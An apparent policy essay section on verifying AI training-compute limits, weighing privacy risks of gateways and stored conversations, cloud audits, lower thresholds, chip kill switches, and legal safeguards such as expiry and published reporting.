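Verifying a compute limit could also lead to mass storage of private data. Counting the operations in a training run doesn't require recording customers' questions, but the need arises when a data centre claims only to serve customers and the verifier wants evidence that it isn't training. The secure gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues would normally hash customers' requests after the data centre has decrypted them, and the operator would have to send a random sample of them to a separate facility for checking.

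The facility would be very unlikely to open any particular conversation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records. If each hash covered a hundred packets of about 200 bytes, those challenges would open 64 megabytes of traffic. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would store 1,260 petabytes in a year, about 20 billion times as much. The facility would need somewhat more than 64 megabytes, because repeating an answer also requires the conversation that led to it.

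Storage is the greater risk because the operator has to keep the full contents of everything the gateway hashes for as long as the agreement requires. If its calculations were exactly repeatable, it could delete the answers and regenerate them from the questions, but it would still have to keep the questions. A company that had promised to delete its customers' conversations would have to break that promise. Courts and police could then demand the stored conversations for reasons unrelated to AI.

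Cankaya and colleagues also mention that the gateway could in principle rewrite customers' prompts to remove hidden messages while preserving the meaning. They leave this to future research because it might make the service worse. Equipment installed under a treaty would also be altering people's words before they reached the AI model.

The limits on data links that Scher and Thiergart favour would avoid these problems. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines, but nobody would have to store any questions. But the limits may become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

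Customers who rent chips to train their own models face a different kind of record. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits in which the cloud provider calculates each customer's compute as

peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × active seconds × number of chips.

A customer who ran 1,000 H100s at 40% of full speed for 30 days would have used about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The provider can work this out from its logs and bills without looking at the customer's data. But a customer could split a job among several providers. To add up the total, the providers would probably have to share records that identify their customers.

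Narula wants governments to stop using private companies as an extension of law enforcement and to reconsider the Bank Secrecy Act, a US law that makes banks collect data on their customers. A system in which cloud providers shared records of their customers' computing would be similar. The providers could make it less intrusive by using secure multiparty computation to add up each customer's totals, so that they learned only who had crossed the threshold. They would still have to check identities to tell when two accounts belonged to the same customer.

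### Lower limits and other rules

Equipment built to check a high limit can often check a lower one. In the running counter described earlier, the limit is a single number, and changing it from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> would take no new hardware. The same equipment could also check other rules. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because the verifier first has to identify the models, data and code. This helps if a treaty needs new rules, but it also makes abuse easier. A government that could demand proof of a run's size could use the same record to demand proof that the training data contained no banned books.

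Better algorithms would create pressure to lower the limit. At the threefold yearly improvement cited by Scher and colleagues, a limit meant to hold capability constant would fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a little over eight years. One server with eight H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could reach the lower limit in about 37 days, so the rule would then cover university departments and small companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that simply lowering thresholds to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. It predicts that regulators will eventually supplement compute thresholds with tests of models' capabilities or outputs. Such tests would be a better response to dangerous small models than a limit that puts every small developer under suspicion.

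Some verification methods are harder to extend to small users than others. In Shavit's scheme, a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many inspections, which would make a government hesitate to lower it. Taps between servers can't detect training inside a single server, which protects the privacy of small developers. A counter built into every AI chip could also measure training inside a single server.

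Rogaway gives a historical reason to worry about expanding monitoring. He writes that the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover devoted very little of its surveillance to law enforcement and mainly targeted political movements, whose activities were rarely illegal. This precedent is more relevant to stored conversations than to FLOP counters, because a count of operations reveals far less than a wiretap.

### Devices that record and devices that disable

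In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the company's H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown features in Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) notes that American policymakers were considering proposals for hardware that could track or disable chips.

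Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August in English and Chinese, rejected both the accusation and the American proposals. Its author was David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes him as a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber argued that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would help hackers, since Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and it undermined users' confidence. Reber did not object to monitoring software that customers know about and have agreed to.

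Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, and China had no easy way to check the company's denial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates location tracking by software as near-term and remote disablement as requiring R&D. To track location, several servers would send the chip cryptographic challenges, and the delay in each reply would show how far away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. The ratings make the regulator's allegation of location tracking more plausible than its allegation of remote disablement, but they don't establish what any particular chip contains.

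Reber's objection is much stronger against devices that disable chips than against devices that only record. Hackers who took over a kill switch could stop a hospital's scanners. If they took over a passive tap, the verifier would lose evidence and the owner might lose secrets, but the machines would keep working. One proposal would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and another would make a chip stop working if it can't confirm its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject remote disablement because it would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, especially the United States, power over everyone else's computers.

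Some designs combine recording and disabling. The security blocks described earlier would both count a chip's operations and shut it down. The secure gateway is meant only to clean and record traffic, but all the traffic passes through it, so whoever controlled it could cut off the data centre. A tap behind an optical splitter is safer in this respect because it only receives a copy of the light. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any equipment that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

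### Safeguards

A fixed-function device does one job that nobody can change after manufacture. This addresses the concern that a recorder could later become a kill switch, as long as the device can't interrupt the traffic. But its hashes cover everything that passed through the cable, so a verifier could still test last year's traffic against a rule adopted this year if the operator had kept the data.

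Publishing the checking code would make such a change visible. If the guarded facility runs only code that both governments have reviewed, neither can secretly add a test, and cloud customers can ask their own experts what the code does with their data. But publication would not protect customers if both governments openly agreed on an intrusive test.

Protection from that has to come from legal limits on use. Narula argues that privacy requires good law as well as good cryptography, and that lawmakers should start by asking what they are trying to achieve. The law could forbid police and other agencies to use the records for anything except enforcing the compute limit. It could also require a vote before anyone lowers the limit, and exempt people who use less than a stated amount of compute from registering or proving anything. Independent courts could enforce these rules within a country.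 A foreign customer could rely on them much less, so it matters more to her that the equipment never collects her data.

Expiry dates would make it harder for temporary monitoring to become permanent. For example, the taps' signing keys could stop working after five years unless each country's legislature renewed them. Unlike with the expiring chip licence, a failure to renew would end the monitoring and leave the chips running.

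Customers' conversations need to be deleted much sooner. If the verifier had to make its challenges within 30 days, the operator would hold about 104 petabytes at a time instead of 1,260. The parties could not repeat a check after that if they found an error in the software. That seems acceptable in exchange for deleting millions of private conversations, but not for deleting training records, which contain customers' questions only if the laboratory trained on them.

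None of these safeguards does much for the public, which might learn only that a laboratory was "compliant", and not what it had built, what its models could do or whose data it had used. If a dangerous model needed little compute to train, the laboratory could still advertise the verdict as a sign that the model was safe.

Open reporting would partly answer this objection. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that AI companies publish most information about how they automate their research, and share only especially sensitive details privately with the government. It would make disclosure compulsory mainly for risk management, incidents and the principles that models are trained to follow. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, similarly combines published safety frameworks with confidential reports to the Department of Commerce,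 and would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

A verification body could publish the number of runs it checked, the number of failed checks and unexplained alarms, and every change to the limit or the checking code. If states objected to revealing their chips' failure rates, the body could publish only annual totals across all countries, although these would hide little if only two countries took part.
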